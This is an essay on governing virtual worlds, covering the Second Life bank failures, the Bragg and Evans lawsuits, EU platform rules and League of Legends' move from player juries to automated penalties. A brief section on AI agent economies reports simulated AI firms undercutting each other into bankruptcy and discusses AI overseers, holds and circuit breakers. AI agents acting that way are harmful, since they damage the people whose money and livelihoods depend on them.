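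About a dozen banks closed, and many depositors couldn't get their money out. ABA Journal's *Second Life Lesson*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some of the banks had paid interest as promised, while others had gambled the deposits or lost them in land deals. Linden Lab's intervention may have destroyed a few banks that could have repaid everyone over time. It also hurt casino owners, who had invested in a business the company tolerated for years and then suddenly lost it. Ginko's depositors suffered mainly because the company had earlier refused to intervene. A rule requiring banks to name their owners and show their assets would have exposed Ginko while it was small and spared any honest banks a blanket ban.

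### Which safeguards worked

Publishing data helped Linden Lab control the currency. Rosedale says residents trusted Linden Lab more than a central bank because it published figures on the money supply and its currency sales. He is not a neutral judge, but critics did use the figures. The Mises Institute's *Coming Second Life Business Cycle* found that the money supply had accelerated at the end of 2006 as the company sold more currency, and warned that such expansions lead to a bust. The currency never crashed. It traded at about 270 Linden dollars to the US dollar before and after the run on Ginko, and the ECB found that it traded at around 260 from 2009 to 2011.

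The same data did not help Ginko's depositors. A deposit was a transfer from one resident to another, so the money supply looked the same whether Ginko was honest or not. Two weeks after Linden Lab announced the bank rule, Engadget's *Linden Lab's banking ban announcement, two weeks on* (2008) found almost no effect in the overall figures, although individual residents had clearly lost money. To protect depositors, Linden Lab would have had to publish, or make the banks publish, what each bank owned and owed.

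More information can also do harm. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated markets in which AI agents ran competing firms. The firms undercut each other until prices fell below cost and they went bankrupt, and letting them see more of their competitors' prices made this worse. This is a reason to be careful with live price feeds, but it hardly justifies hiding the money supply or a bank's debts.

Reversing transactions works best before the money has moved on. In May 2026 a player attacked Prosperous Universe, an online game about trade, by creating fuel out of nothing and selling it to an automated trader that created currency to pay for it. *Under Attack* (Michi, 2026) recounts how the developers deleted the attacker's accounts, searched the database's event log for the bug and published a chart of the money supply. The trader had created roughly 10 billion units of currency, but much of it disappeared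 with the deleted accounts. The attacker had already spent some of the rest on other commodities, and recovering that money would have meant taking it from the sellers. Reversal would have done even less for Ginko's depositors, because Ginko kept so little of their money in reserve.

Linden Lab announced the bank rule two weeks before it took effect, and the notice started new runs. Finextra's *Second Life cracks down on unregulated banks* reported that residents rushed to withdraw from JT Financial, Midas Bank and BCX Bank as the news spread. The first to withdraw got paid, and the rest had to hope that some money was left. Linden Lab could have frozen withdrawals first and then divided each bank's remaining money among its depositors in proportion to what each was owed. Advance notice is usually fair, and casino owners should have had some. It had worked better for the stipend cuts of 2005,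 when residents could gain little by acting before their neighbors.

State regulators now license the company that handles Second Life residents' US dollar balances. Linden Lab created that company, Tilia, which also processes payments. The Singapore-based firm Thunes completed its purchase of Tilia in 2025, according to Modemworld's *LL competes Tilia sale to Thunes what you need to know* (2025), and Linden Lab says the sale required regulatory approval. PYMNTS's *Thunes Tackles US Gaming Market With Tilia Acquisition* reports that Tilia holds licenses in 48 US states and territories. These licenses give regulators power over Tilia that nobody had over Ginko. But Linden Lab still decides how many Linden dollars exist, and its policies still ban gambling and unlicensed banks.

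### Permeability and economies of AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose safeguards for economies in which AI agents trade with each other. They call such an economy a sandbox economy, and define its permeability as the extent to which events inside it affect the outside economy, and the reverse. They expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people design something else. One risk is contagion, in which a crisis inside spreads to the outside economy. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading apparently caused a sudden collapse in share prices. Another risk, which they consider perhaps the most significant challenge of a permeable economy, is that agents will displace human workers while the gains go to those who can afford the best agents. But they don't want to seal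 the agent economy off completely, because it would be useless with no connection to the outside.

The ECB's study offers a rough scale of permeability. Closed currencies have almost no link to real money, one-way currencies can be bought but not sold back, and two-way currencies can be bought and sold. Habitat's tokens belong at the closed end and Linden dollars at the two-way end. An operator can't always choose where its currency sits on this scale. In 2009 an executive of Ebank, a player-run bank in EVE Online, broke the rules by selling depositors' in-game money to other players for real currency, according to Opinio Juris' *Financial Scams and Lessons from the Metaverse* (2009). Tomašev and colleagues similarly describe permeability as a collective result that no single party controls.

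Ginko also shows that testing only for contagion would be too narrow. In late 2007, residents held just over $13 million in Linden dollars. The ECB would rightly consider that too little to disturb any country's economy, but Stephanie Roberts still lost her savings. A regulator that tested only for contagion could approve an agent economy that ruins the people whose agents trade in it.

The DeepMind paper's main proposals would have done more for Habitat than for Second Life:

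| Proposal | Habitat | Second Life |
|---|---|---|
| Separate currency for agents | Kept the damage inside the game | Gave little protection, because residents could exchange it for dollars |
| AI overseers that can place temporary holds | Could have frozen the new fortunes within minutes | Had no rule to enforce against Ginko before 2008 |
| Tamper-proof records | Would have revealed the trick without any pleading | Would have shown payments to Ginko, but not what it owned elsewhere |
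| Legal liability | Mattered little, as nobody lost much | Could have given depositors someone to sue, if they could identify the owner |
| Small pilots | Worked: the pricing error came to light in a pilot | Could have capped deposits while problems emerged |

Temporary holds are riskier than the table suggests. Freezing a player's tokens for an hour does little harm, but when an overseer freezes a bank, every depositor learns that something is wrong. Ginko's own freeze didn't calm its depositors. An overseer that can stop withdrawals therefore needs a plan for paying depositors afterwards. The DeepMind paper leaves the hardest cases to human experts, who will need time to decide them.

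Habitat's players had to walk across town with their dolls, so a daily report was just about good enough. Software agents could make the same fourteen trips in seconds, which would leave operators little time to respond. Some delay is therefore useful for safety, although *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) counts it as a drawback of ordinary money because it slows down agents that make many tiny payments. Linden Lab limited how much currency each resident could trade in a day or a month, depending on how long they had been in the world. In an interview for Wong's *How real money works in Second Life* (2006), Zdanowski called these limits "circuit breakers". *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests a more elaborate version that would first raise costs for particular agents or slow them down, and pause the whole economy only if necessary.

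These safeguards mainly monitor traders, but the operator caused much of the trouble in both worlds. Habitat's designers set the wrong prices, and Linden Lab closed the casinos without warning after tolerating them for years. An AI administrator that issues a currency could make either mistake, and its overseers might not treat an official price or policy as an anomaly. Someone outside the operator should therefore see every change it makes to prices and the money supply, and have the power to delay large ones.

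## How courts, regulators and departing users have checked operators

In May 2007 a federal judge in Philadelphia refused to enforce part of Second Life's terms of service against a resident whose account Linden Lab had frozen. The company rewrote the terms within four months, and in 2011 the same judge enforced the new version. A court can hold an operator accountable for a decision, but the operator still writes the terms that later courts apply. European law now requires online platforms to explain their decisions and hear appeals. Users can always leave, although they usually lose more by leaving the longer they have stayed.

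### The land Marc Bragg bought

Marc Bragg, a Pennsylvania lawyer, joined Second Life in 2005. He traded virtual land and sold other residents fireworks he had made. Linden Lab sold new land at auction, and bidding for a whole region normally started at $1,000.

The fullest account of what Bragg did comes from the brief of his opponent, Linden Lab, which Duranske (2007) excerpted at length in *Bragg v. Linden Lab*. According to Linden, on April 29, 2006, Bragg and another resident reached the auction pages for two regions that were not yet on the public list. They started both auctions with bids of zero and had almost no competition until a third resident joined in the last few minutes. That resident won one region for $151, and Bragg won the other, Taesot, for $300.01. Bragg said that the pages were open to anyone and that he had only edited a web address, which he called "backwards browsing".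 Linden accused him of tricking its computers and brought counterclaims under state and federal computer-crime laws.

Linden's system had congratulated Bragg on his purchase and charged him for it. Just over two hours later, an employee told him that the sale appeared to be "the result of an exploit" and that Linden would take the land back and refund the money, according to his brief in Virtually Blind's *Bragg v. Linden Lab Update*.

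If Linden had stopped there, the case would have been about $300. But it froze Bragg's whole account, which held $1,970.79 in cash and his other land and goods. He valued the virtual property at about $6,000, according to Fortune's *Virtual worlds real litigation* (2007). Bragg may well have deserved to lose Taesot, but it is much harder to see why he should have lost everything else before anyone outside the company had heard his side.

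### What the contract allowed

Bragg sued in October 2006, and Linden asked the court to send the case to arbitration, a private hearing with a binding result. Bragg had clicked "accept" on terms that allowed the company to close his account "at any time for any reason or no reason". The terms also let Linden alone decide whether he had broken the rules, keep his money on suspicion of fraud, and change the contract by posting a new one on its website. Residents had to take complaints to three arbitrators in San Francisco, under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. The arbitration clause began on the fourteenth line of the thirteenth paragraph, under the heading "General Provisions".

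Robreno (2007), in *Bragg v. Linden Research, Inc.*, applied California's two-part test of whether a contract is unconscionable. The procedural part concerns how the parties made the agreement, including whether one side had all the bargaining power or hid a term. The substantive part concerns how one-sided the terms are. A court must find some of both, but it needs less evidence of unfair bargaining when the terms are very one-sided, and vice versa.

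Judge Eduardo Robreno found both. Even an experienced lawyer could only take the terms or leave them, and Linden had buried the arbitration clause. Nor could Bragg have found better terms elsewhere, because no other virtual world gave its users property rights in land. On substance, Linden could help itself to a customer's money while the customer had to start an expensive proceeding to get it back. For a claim of $75,000, Robreno estimated an administrative charge of $2,625 and a fee of $4,875 for each arbitrator:

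*$2,625 + (3 × $4,875) = $17,250*

Bragg would have had to advance half of that, $8,625, which is more than the roughly $8,000 in property and cash that he said Linden had taken. Linden's own estimate of his share was $3,750, still far more than the cost of filing a lawsuit. The hearings would also have been confidential, so Linden would have learned from every case, while each new customer would have had no access to earlier ones.

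Linden then offered to drop two of the arbitrators, pay the initial fees and hold the hearing in Philadelphia. Robreno declined to rewrite the contract for the company. This was the right decision for other customers, because a company that can repair an unfair clause for the one customer who challenges it has no reason to write a fair one for the rest.

Judge Robreno also kept the company's founder, Philip Rosedale, as a defendant. Rosedale had advertised Second Life by promising ownership, and Robreno compared him to a hawker outside a circus tent. Rosedale had told a magazine, "What you have in Second Life is real and it is yours."

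None of this decided whether Bragg owned anything or whether Linden had been right to freeze his account. A trial was due in December 2007, but the two sides settled confidentially on October 4, according to Duranske's later post, also titled *Bragg v. Linden Lab* (2007). Linden restored the account. Duranske guessed that it had also paid Bragg a substantial sum, but said this was speculation.

The lawsuit led an operator to give back something it had wanted to keep, which LambdaMOO's ballots never did. But it took 17 months and a plaintiff who was himself a lawyer. It also ended in the kind of secrecy that Robreno had criticized in the arbitration clause, so other residents couldn't use the outcome.

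### How operators rewrote their terms

Linden changed its terms on September 18, 2007, while the case was still going on. Under the new terms, described in *Linden Lab Changes Second Life Terms of Service* (Duranske, 2007), residents with claims under $10,000 could use arbitration by telephone, online or in writing. The arbitration group that Linden recommended charged consumers at most $185. Larger claims had to go to court in San Francisco. Anyone who filed elsewhere risked paying up to $1,000 of Linden's legal fees.

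Duranske thought this was probably a good change for most users, and it clearly was for disputes over small sums. But many banned residents mainly want their accounts back, and the new terms sent every request for reinstatement to the San Francisco courts, however little money was involved.

Linden also stopped promising ownership. Around the end of August 2007, it changed a button on its website from "Own Virtual Land" to "Get Virtual Land". It dropped the word "owned" from its description of Second Life as a world "imagined, created, and owned by its residents". By 2010, the headings in Linden Lab's *Terms of Service Archive/Through 5 October 2010* described both land and Linden dollars as things "That We License". Residents who refused the new terms could no longer reach the land they had paid for.

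That year, four residents sued over closed accounts and confiscated property, in the same court as Bragg and with the same lawyer. This time, Robreno (2011), in *Evans et al v. Linden Research, Inc. et al*, upheld the contract and transferred the case to California. He still saw some unfairness in the bargaining, because residents could not negotiate and had no comparable world to go to. But he found that the terms themselves had become reasonable, since nobody had to travel for a small claim or pay for three arbitrators. *Second Life Forum Selection Clause Upheld* (2011), on Eric Goldman's blog, noted that Linden had basically copied eBay's approach.

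All four plaintiffs had clicked "I Agree" on the 2010 terms before they sued. Robreno treated this as knowing consent, which it was in the sense that the full text had been on the screen. But a resident with years of work stored in Second Life had much more to lose by refusing than a newcomer did, and so was less free to decline.

In California the parties argued about what residents had ever owned. Linden's lawyer told the court, "You have to remember this stuff isn't real. It's a game on a computer." Linden argued that residents owned the copyright in what they made, and that it could delete the copies on its servers without taking anything from the residents. The plaintiffs compared virtual land to an internet domain name, which people buy and sell even though it is only an entry in a system someone else runs.

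In a 2012 order, also titled *Evans et al v. Linden Research, Inc. et al*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed as a class action only for people whose accounts Linden had suspended or closed. It refused to certify a broader class of everyone who had bought or sold land or goods after hearing the promises of ownership. It also rejected Carl Evans, the first plaintiff, as a class representative because his messages to other residents had drawn over 100 abuse reports. Judge Donna Ryu wrote that a central question was whether the terms allowing Linden to confiscate property were enforceable.

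The parties settled before anyone answered the question. modemworld.me's *Evans et al vs Linden Lab L$43 million settlement* (2013) reported a first agreement to pay about $172,000, in Linden dollars, to some 57,000 people, or about $3 each. modemworld.me's *Evans et al vs Linden Lab judge Ryu OKs revised settlement* (2013) gave the revised terms as L$2 per square meter of land and $15 per account for other goods. Taesot covered 60,592 square meters, so a region of that size would have brought L$121,184. That was about $485 at the exchange rate implied by the first agreement, less than half of Linden's starting price for a region in 2006.

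Other operators kept arbitration and made the clause easier to see. Google closed SuperPoke! Pets, an online game in which people had spent real money on virtual animals, in March 2012. *Google Virtual Pet Suit Sent To Arbitration* (Broady, 2012) reports that a federal judge sent the owners' class action to arbitration that July. Meta tells American users of its Quest games, in capital letters, that they are accepting arbitration and giving up class actions. Making the clause prominent addresses Robreno's complaint about a buried clause, but it doesn't give users any more say over its terms.

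### Disputes between neighbors

Even a perfectly fair contract with the operator would do little to protect one resident from another. Fairfield's *Anti-social Contracts* (2008) explains why. Suppose every user promises the operator not to harass anyone, and Bob harasses Alice. Bob has broken his contract with the operator, but Alice isn't a party to it and can't enforce it. She can only complain and hope the operator acts, and the operator may prefer to keep collecting Bob's subscription.

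Alice could ask everybody she meets to sign a separate agreement with her, but that is unworkable in a large population. A world of 1,000 people would need 499,500 agreements, and the next person to join would need 1,000 more. Somebody could also refuse to sign and still benefit from everyone else's good behavior. Ordinary law avoids these problems because its rules against assault, fraud and trespass bind people who never agreed to them.

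An operator's terms could let users enforce each other's promises. Fairfield found that operators don't write such terms, and he saw two drawbacks if they did. People who had suffered no harm could sue, and courts usually award money for a broken contract, whereas a user with a complaint wants the other user to stop. Fairfield preferred to treat an account as a kind of property with conditions attached, as in some housing developments, where any homeowner can enforce a rule against any other. He expected operators to resist, since property rights for users would limit operators' control.

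Other countries had already gone beyond contract law in protecting players' virtual goods. A Chinese court ordered an operator to return virtual goods to a player after someone hacked his account, and a South Korean judge studied 480 convictions for stealing virtual property. In the United States, the police did little for a player who lost goods worth $3,800.

Fairfield's diagnosis is convincing, but his remedy would reach only serious cases. Few people will sue a stranger, perhaps in another country, over an evening of insults, and anyone who did would need the operator's records to identify that person. Residents will still depend on whoever administers the world to settle everyday disputes. They most need a way to challenge the administrator when it ignores them or punishes the wrong person.

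### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives users several such ways. It covers services that store what users post, and it puts further duties on platforms that show those posts to the public. When a platform restricts a user, the main duties are:

1. The platform must have set out its rules in clear language beforehand, including how it uses automated decisions and human review. It must apply the rules with regard for users' fundamental rights.
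2. It must give the user a specific statement of reasons, which covers the facts it relied on, the law or rule it applied, whether it used automation, and how to appeal.
3. It must offer a free internal appeal for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform may not decide appeals solely by automated means.
4. The user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must cooperate in good faith and normally pays the fees if the user wins. Users can still go to court.

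An operator that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. No court in Bragg's case had comparable power to make Linden change how it treated its other users.

Rules like these would have given Bragg a proper explanation from Linden, a review by its staff and then a cheap outside opinion. But the Act might not have covered him. It requires platforms to give reasons and hear appeals when they act because of information that a user has provided. That plainly includes a chat message or an indecent statue. It is less clear whether it includes a bid in an auction that was not supposed to be open, or a player's use of a program that aims for him. Virtual worlds punish a lot of conduct of this second kind.

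The outside bodies also can't impose their decisions. A platform has to take part, but it may then refuse to restore the account, leaving the user to sue. This is a serious weakness, but a published record of refusals would limit it by embarrassing the platform and giving a regulator a reason to investigate. The share of cases that users win is a poor measure of how often a platform is wrong overall, because users choose which disputes to bring and most never bring one.

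Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are exempt from the duties on internal appeals and outside bodies. A volunteer-run world like LambdaMOO would therefore be exempt from half the listed duties. This is sensible, since a few unpaid programmers could hardly run an appeals department, but it leaves their users with little recourse beyond leaving.

The third duty matters most for an AI administrator. A platform may let an AI system ban people, but may not let it decide their appeals alone. The Act doesn't say how much of a case the human has to examine. An employee who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour might technically count as supervision, though users would gain almost nothing from it.

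### Thousands of communities nobody has heard of

Most of the worlds in this history are famous because something unusual happened in them, such as an election, a lawsuit or a scandal that reached the newspapers. For *Governing online goods*, Frey, Zhong and colleagues (2022) collected data on tens of thousands of user-run communities to see what is normal.

The researchers studied 9,855 servers for Minecraft, a building game that anyone can host, and 67,462 discussion groups on Reddit. They also studied 45 unauthorized World of Warcraft servers, where players run pirated copies of the game, that had enough surviving records to analyze. They counted written rules for Reddit and World of Warcraft, and for Minecraft they counted add-on programs that help govern a server, for example by restricting who may enter. They tested whether older, larger or more active communities had more of these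 rules or programs.

| | Minecraft | Reddit | World of Warcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities | 9,855 | 67,462 | 45 |
| Median age | 2 months | 30 months | 86 months |
| Median members | 4 | 65 | not available |
| Median rules or add-ons | 7 | 7 | 81 |

Larger and older communities generally had more rules on all three platforms, though on Reddit age by itself was associated with slightly fewer. World of Warcraft servers had roughly 9 percent more rules for each additional year of age. But size, age and activity together explained only 7 to 17 percent of the variation, depending on the model. The study also doesn't show whether rules help a community grow or growth forces it to write rules, though Frey and colleagues suspected both.

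They then trained a program to sort the rules by type. The founders of these small communities told people what they should or must do without naming a penalty in about 84 percent of the rules, and threatened one in only around 8 percent. The human coders who prepared the training examples had often disagreed about these categories, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap is too wide for that to change the overall pattern much.

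The famous cases are unusual. On 31 percent of the Minecraft servers, nobody came back weekly, and in 79 percent of the Reddit groups, nobody posted five comments in a month. The typical community has a handful of members and fails because they lose interest, not because they overthrow its administrator or take him to court. Even this sample makes the average community look more successful than it is, because it includes only Reddit groups that had posted rules in a standard format and only pirate servers whose rules had survived.

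LambdaMOO's petitions and EVE Online's council are therefore poor guides to how most online places work, but better guides to the few that grow large and last, where people have invested enough to fight. An AI system that administers a sizable society would be working in one of those few.

### When leaving works

Bartle argued that if users can leave for any of thousands of other communities, an administrator who treats them badly should end up with no users. The retreats by CCP in 2011 and Jagex in 2026 support his argument.

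Schneider, De Filippi and colleagues (2021), in *Modular Politics*, were more pessimistic about the governance of online communities. Most community software gives the founder and a few appointed moderators unchecked power. It has a button for banning members but no tools for holding elections, limiting moderators' terms or calling juries. Users have to build those tools themselves, so most communities end up ruled by one person or a small group. Schneider and colleagues regard Wikipedia and the Debian operating system, which are governed much more democratically, as exceptions.

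Both claims can be true. Competition can punish a bad administrator without giving anyone a vote, because people who leave one autocrat's server usually arrive at another's. An earlier Minecraft study by Frey and Sumner, which Frey and colleagues summarize, is consistent with this. It found that administrators had more power on servers with more players and more engaged players. One would expect the opposite if players mainly looked for weak rulers. They may want somebody to stop vandals from wrecking their houses, and accept a powerful administrator to get that protection.

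Schneider and colleagues propose that software supply elections, juries and other procedures as ready-made parts that communities could combine and carry from one platform to another. They admit that people could use the same parts to build an oppressive regime, and they had not yet tested their guess that accountability would improve overall. Although the proposal would make it easier to set up a better administrator, users might still find it just as hard to leave a worse one.

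Leaving is hard mainly because people who leave alone lose the company of their friends. Suppose ten friends share a world that each of them values at 3 points, plus 1 point for every other friend who is there. A rival world is worth 5 points, plus the same bonus for each friend. Everyone now has 3 + 9 = 12 points, and would have 5 + 9 = 14 if all ten moved. But whoever moves first gets only 5, so nobody goes. The operator can make its world much worse before anyone would gain by leaving alone.

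Property makes leaving even harder. If each friend also has a house worth 4 points that must stay behind, the old world is worth 16 points to each of them. Even a perfectly organized move to the better world, worth 14, would then leave them all worse off. Second Life landowners were in roughly this position in 2010, when Linden presented them with new terms.

Uru's players managed to move together, but only after the operator had shut their world down, when nobody had to go first because nobody could stay. An operator could make such a move easier while its world is still running by letting users take their contact lists and copies of what they have built. Linden's lawyer had a point that residents kept the copyright in their creations, but a copyright is of little use to someone who can't log in to the server that holds their only copy.

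## How League of Legends moved from player juries to automated penalties

Everyday insults between players rarely reach a court, so operators have to deal with them. In May 2011 Riot Games, the company behind League of Legends, handed much of this work to juries of players through a system called the Tribunal. Riot closed the Tribunal in early 2014 and then built software that now issues penalties within minutes. It trained the software partly on the jurors' verdicts.

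In a League of Legends match, two teams of five players, many of them strangers, compete for 20 to 50 minutes. The battlefield resets after each match, but accounts, rankings and disciplinary records carry over. One player can ruin the match for four teammates by dying on purpose, which gives the enemy gold and experience. Players call this "intentional feeding". It is hard to prove because bad players also die a lot.

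### Punish or pardon

After a match, players could report each other in one of ten categories, such as verbal abuse or intentional feeding. According to *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (Blackburn and Kwak, 2014), once a player had collected hundreds of reports over dozens of matches, Riot combined up to five of those matches, chosen at random, into a case. Jurors saw the chat logs, the scoreboards and the reporters' comments, but no names. Riot withheld some kinds of report, including complaints that a player was unskilled.

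At the Tribunal's launch, jurors had to be at level 30, the highest level, and have no bans on their record, according to PC Gamer. *Governance in League of Legends* (Kou and Nardi, 2014), a two-year study for which Kou judged more than 1,200 cases, reported that the requirement had dropped to level 20. A juror could punish, pardon or skip, and could judge up to 20 cases a day. Riot set a minimum time for each decision and gave jurors no way to confer inside the Tribunal. Riot didn't disclose how many people judged each case, but *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015) put the number at 100 to 150. If a majority voted to punish, Riot chose the penalty, from a one-day suspension for a first offense up to a permanent ban.

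Riot at first paid jurors five points of in-game currency, worth about two cents, for each vote that matched the majority. A juror who wanted the points had to guess how the others would vote, and the safest guess was "punish". Players who tallied the verdicts got different results for how often jurors punished. KitGuru's *Less than 10 per cent of LoL tribunal cases end in pardon* reported one count. In another, which Kou and Nardi quote, jurors punished 62 percent of accused players who had never typed "noob", and a higher share of those who had. Even by that count, a juror who always voted to punish, without reading the cases, would have matched the majority more than six times in ten. Riot later dropped the payment but still showed jurors an accuracy score based on how often they matched the majority.

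### How players made precedent

Riot's code of conduct used deliberately vague language, such as telling players to show "humility in victory, and grace in defeat". A Tribunal designer told Kou and Nardi that the company also used the verdicts to learn what players considered appropriate.

Players worked out in public which behavior deserved punishment. Riot sent each punished player a "reform card" containing the evidence, with a permanent link anyone could open. Some players posted their cards on the official forum and asked whether they had deserved the punishment. A new juror asked about a player whose only offense was typing "gg noobs" (good game, beginners) after a match, and another player compared it to insulting opponents while shaking hands after a sports game. One player downloaded many cases and found that jurors punished a racial slur 87 percent of the time when the accused had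 used it once, and every time when the accused had used it at least four times. Volunteers also wrote a guide that defined each offense and revised it when others objected. Riot put the guide at the top of the forum.

None of this bound a juror, but it gave players something like case law, which LambdaMOO's arbitration never had.

Riot had the final say on penalties. When one suspended player complained on the forum, a Riot director posting as Pendragon reviewed the account, listed offenses that included sending people pornographic links, and made the suspension permanent. Another player had limited his insults to the chat before and after matches, which jurors could not see. Pendragon could see it and upheld the ban. Both players probably deserved their penalties, but the risk of losing an account by complaining will discourage some people with a good case.

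### How good were the verdicts?

Jeffrey Lin, the neuroscientist who designed Riot's social systems, gave two very different figures for how often the Tribunal agreed with Riot's own staff. In a 2013 talk, he said they agreed on about 80 percent of cases and that the staff were less lenient, which would mean juries were letting off some players whom the company would have punished. Two years later, in MIT Technology Review's *A Video-Game Algorithm to Solve Online Abuse* (2015), the figure was 98 percent. Lin may have been counting different kinds of cases, but Riot published only a few summary figures, so nobody outside could check. Riot Games' *Will Tribunal Return?* (2018) called the Tribunal "sometimes wildly inaccurate" and blamed the old payments to jurors in particular.

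Blackburn and Kwak tested whether a program could predict the juries' verdicts. In April 2013 they collected every available case from North America, Western Europe and South Korea, a total of 1,460,344 cases built from 10.9 million reports. They trained a classifier on statistics about how the match went, who had reported whom, and what people had typed. They scored the chat by averaging the pleasantness of its words, as rated in an earlier psychological study.

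They measured success by AUC, the chance that the program, given one punished case and one pardoned case, will rate the punished one as more likely to deserve punishment. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The last two rows use the same measure to show how well the program identified cases in which the jurors agreed overwhelmingly.

| Task | Match statistics only | Reports only | Chat only | Everything |
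|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish or pardon, all cases | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Spotting overwhelming pardons | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Spotting overwhelming punishments | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The program was best at recognizing people whom almost everybody would pardon. Blackburn and Kwak sensibly suggested using it for clear cases and leaving borderline ones to jurors. They also went further, and this part is less convincing. They set their overall score of 0.80 beside the 80 percent agreement between juries and staff, and concluded that software could replace the jurors with no real loss of accuracy. But an AUC of 0.80 does not mean that the program got 80 percent of cases right. Even if it had, it was predicting the jury, and the jury already differed from the staff. Suppose the program matched the jury on 80 percent of cases, the jury matched the staff on 80 percent,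 and the two sets of disagreements were unrelated. The program would agree with the staff when both matches held or when both failed:

*0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68*

So the program would match the staff on only 68 percent of cases. The study is still good evidence that verdicts followed patterns a machine could learn, but much weaker evidence that a machine could do the jurors' job.

### Penalties within minutes

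Riot described the closure of the Tribunal as an upgrade. In spring 2015, Kotaku Australia reported Lin's explanation that jurors were biased toward punishing because they saw only bad behavior, that the process was too slow to teach offenders anything, and that it worked only in English. The last reason is puzzling, since Blackburn and Kwak had collected 220,614 cases from South Korea, and most of the chat in them was in Korean. Lin promised that the Tribunal would return, but in 2018 Riot said it wasn't coming back any time soon.

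The Tribunal's replacement began testing in North America in 2015. Like the Tribunal, it starts with a report from another player, but it can penalize a player for a single bad match. Software reads the chat log and decides whether it contains abuse. If it does, the software sends the offender a reform card showing the abusive messages and the penalty. The software also considers whether the person reporting has made false accusations before. Riot planned to have staff check the first few thousand cases by hand, according to PC Gamer's *League of Legends introduces automated 'player reform' system*.

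The strongest argument for the change is that fewer punished players reoffended after it. In Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?*, Lin reported that half of punished players stayed out of trouble for three months when Riot told them only what kind of offense they had committed. The figure was 70 percent when players received a reform card with the evidence (MIT Technology Review reports 65 percent), though the cards could take two weeks to a month to arrive. It rose to 92 percent once software delivered the cards within minutes.

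Speed probably helped, because people can connect a penalty to something they typed ten minutes ago. But these three groups were different. The Tribunal tried people with hundreds of reports against them, whereas the software could catch somebody after a single outburst. Lin's own research had found that the 1 percent of players who were consistently abusive produced only about 5 percent of the abuse, and that most of it came from ordinary people having a bad day. Many of those people would have behaved well the next day without any card. Riot also counted players as reformed if they received no further penalty, which would have included players who switched from slurs to sarcasm, since the software usually missed sarcasm.

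Lin also gave a false-positive rate of 1 in 5,000 but did not make clear what the 5,000 were. If they were penalties, the system hardly ever punished an innocent player. If they were innocent players whose chat the software had checked, every million such checks would produce 200 wrongful penalties.

The software also makes less allowance for context than a jury can. Riot Games' *Instant Feedback System FAQ* tells players that retaliation is never an excuse. That rule is defensible and easy to apply consistently, but jurors reading the same log could pardon a player who had put up with half an hour of abuse before answering back once.

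### From insults to sabotage

Riot admitted in 2018 that its software had not made much progress against deliberate bad play, and that it had not replaced the influence players felt they had as jurors. In a */dev* post in spring 2025, Riot announced better detection of this sabotage and estimated that it would ban about ten times as many players a day for it. Riot had tested the system on live matches to reduce mistakes, and it would tell players the name of anyone punished because of their report. It refused to say what the system looked for, because saboteurs would use the information to evade it.

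Since about March 2026, when version 26.5 came out, Riot has banned people from playing, not only from chatting, for hate speech and threats of violence. Riot said it made the change because it was "confident in our detection models". U.GG's *Patch 26.10 Lets League of Legends Players End Ruined Games Early* covered another update that year, which gave players back a small decision by letting them end a match that a saboteur has spoiled.

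The models can still fail when conditions change. In July, GRYOnline.pl's *Graczy LoL Classic zaczęły dopadać absurdalne bany, a moderacja nie widzi problemu* reported that many innocent testers of League Classic were being banned days before its launch. The article attributed the bans to faulty security systems and quoted an explanation that they resulted from running an old game with new systems.

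A case from November 2026 shows how little players can now learn from a penalty. Riot suspended the streamer Simon Hofverberg, known as Thebausffs, from all his accounts for three days (Kicevski, 2026, *Thebausffs' League of Legends Accounts Are All Temporarily Suspended*). The notice cited player reports and an automated system, and listed idling, giving up early and hurting his team's chances as possible grounds. He had died 18 times in his last match, and spent much of it roaming the map instead of helping his partner. Earlier that week, on another account, he had died 22 times, and a viewer complained that he hadn't received even a 30-minute lock. The system may have counted both matches, or it may have distinguished between them. Tribunal jurors would have argued on the forum about whether he was sabotaging his team or just playing an eccentric strategy, but his viewers had only the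 scores to argue from.

### Counter-Strike kept its jurors

Valve also trained software on players' verdicts, but it kept players as the judges. In its game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, players used a system called Overwatch to review recordings of suspected cheaters and decide whether to convict them. Valve used their decisions to train VACnet, a detector that looked for suspicious play and sent the cases it found to the reviewers.

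Before the detector arrived, reviewers convicted in 15 to 30 percent of cases, according to Harvard's *Valve using machine learning and deep learning to catch cheaters on CS:GO*. In PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*, Valve's John McDonald put the conviction rate for cases the detector submitted at 80 to 95 percent. That saved reviewers a lot of time, though it doesn't show how much cheating the detector missed. McDonald also explained that when reviewers recognized a new kind of cheating, the detector could learn it from their verdicts. McDonald (2018) said regular retraining picked up new cheats within hours and certain types had become a hundred times rarer.

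This arrangement also helps Valve notice if the detector starts flagging honest players, because reviewers will acquit them and the conviction rate will fall. But this works only while the reviewers are people. Kotaku Australia described a fan who built a program called HestiaNet, connected it to their own account, and let it review cases, where it reported 14,782 suspects. One such program does little harm, but if many reviewers were programs trained on earlier verdicts, Valve's detector would be learning from other programs.

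*How to Govern the Metaverse* (Sparrow, 2021) still listed Counter-Strike's Overwatch as active in October 2021. Valve replaced that version of the game with Counter-Strike 2 in 2023, so these figures describe the older game.

### Does a trained model speak for the jury?

Riot could argue that players still set the standards in League of Legends, because the software was trained on jurors' decisions about what deserved punishment and now applies their judgment faster than they could. Lin, in *More Science Behind Shaping Player Behavior in Online Games*, described machine learning similarly, as a way to learn "what players believe is OK or not OK". The argument has some merit, since software trained on millions of votes is probably closer to players' views than a list of forbidden words drawn up by the company's lawyers.

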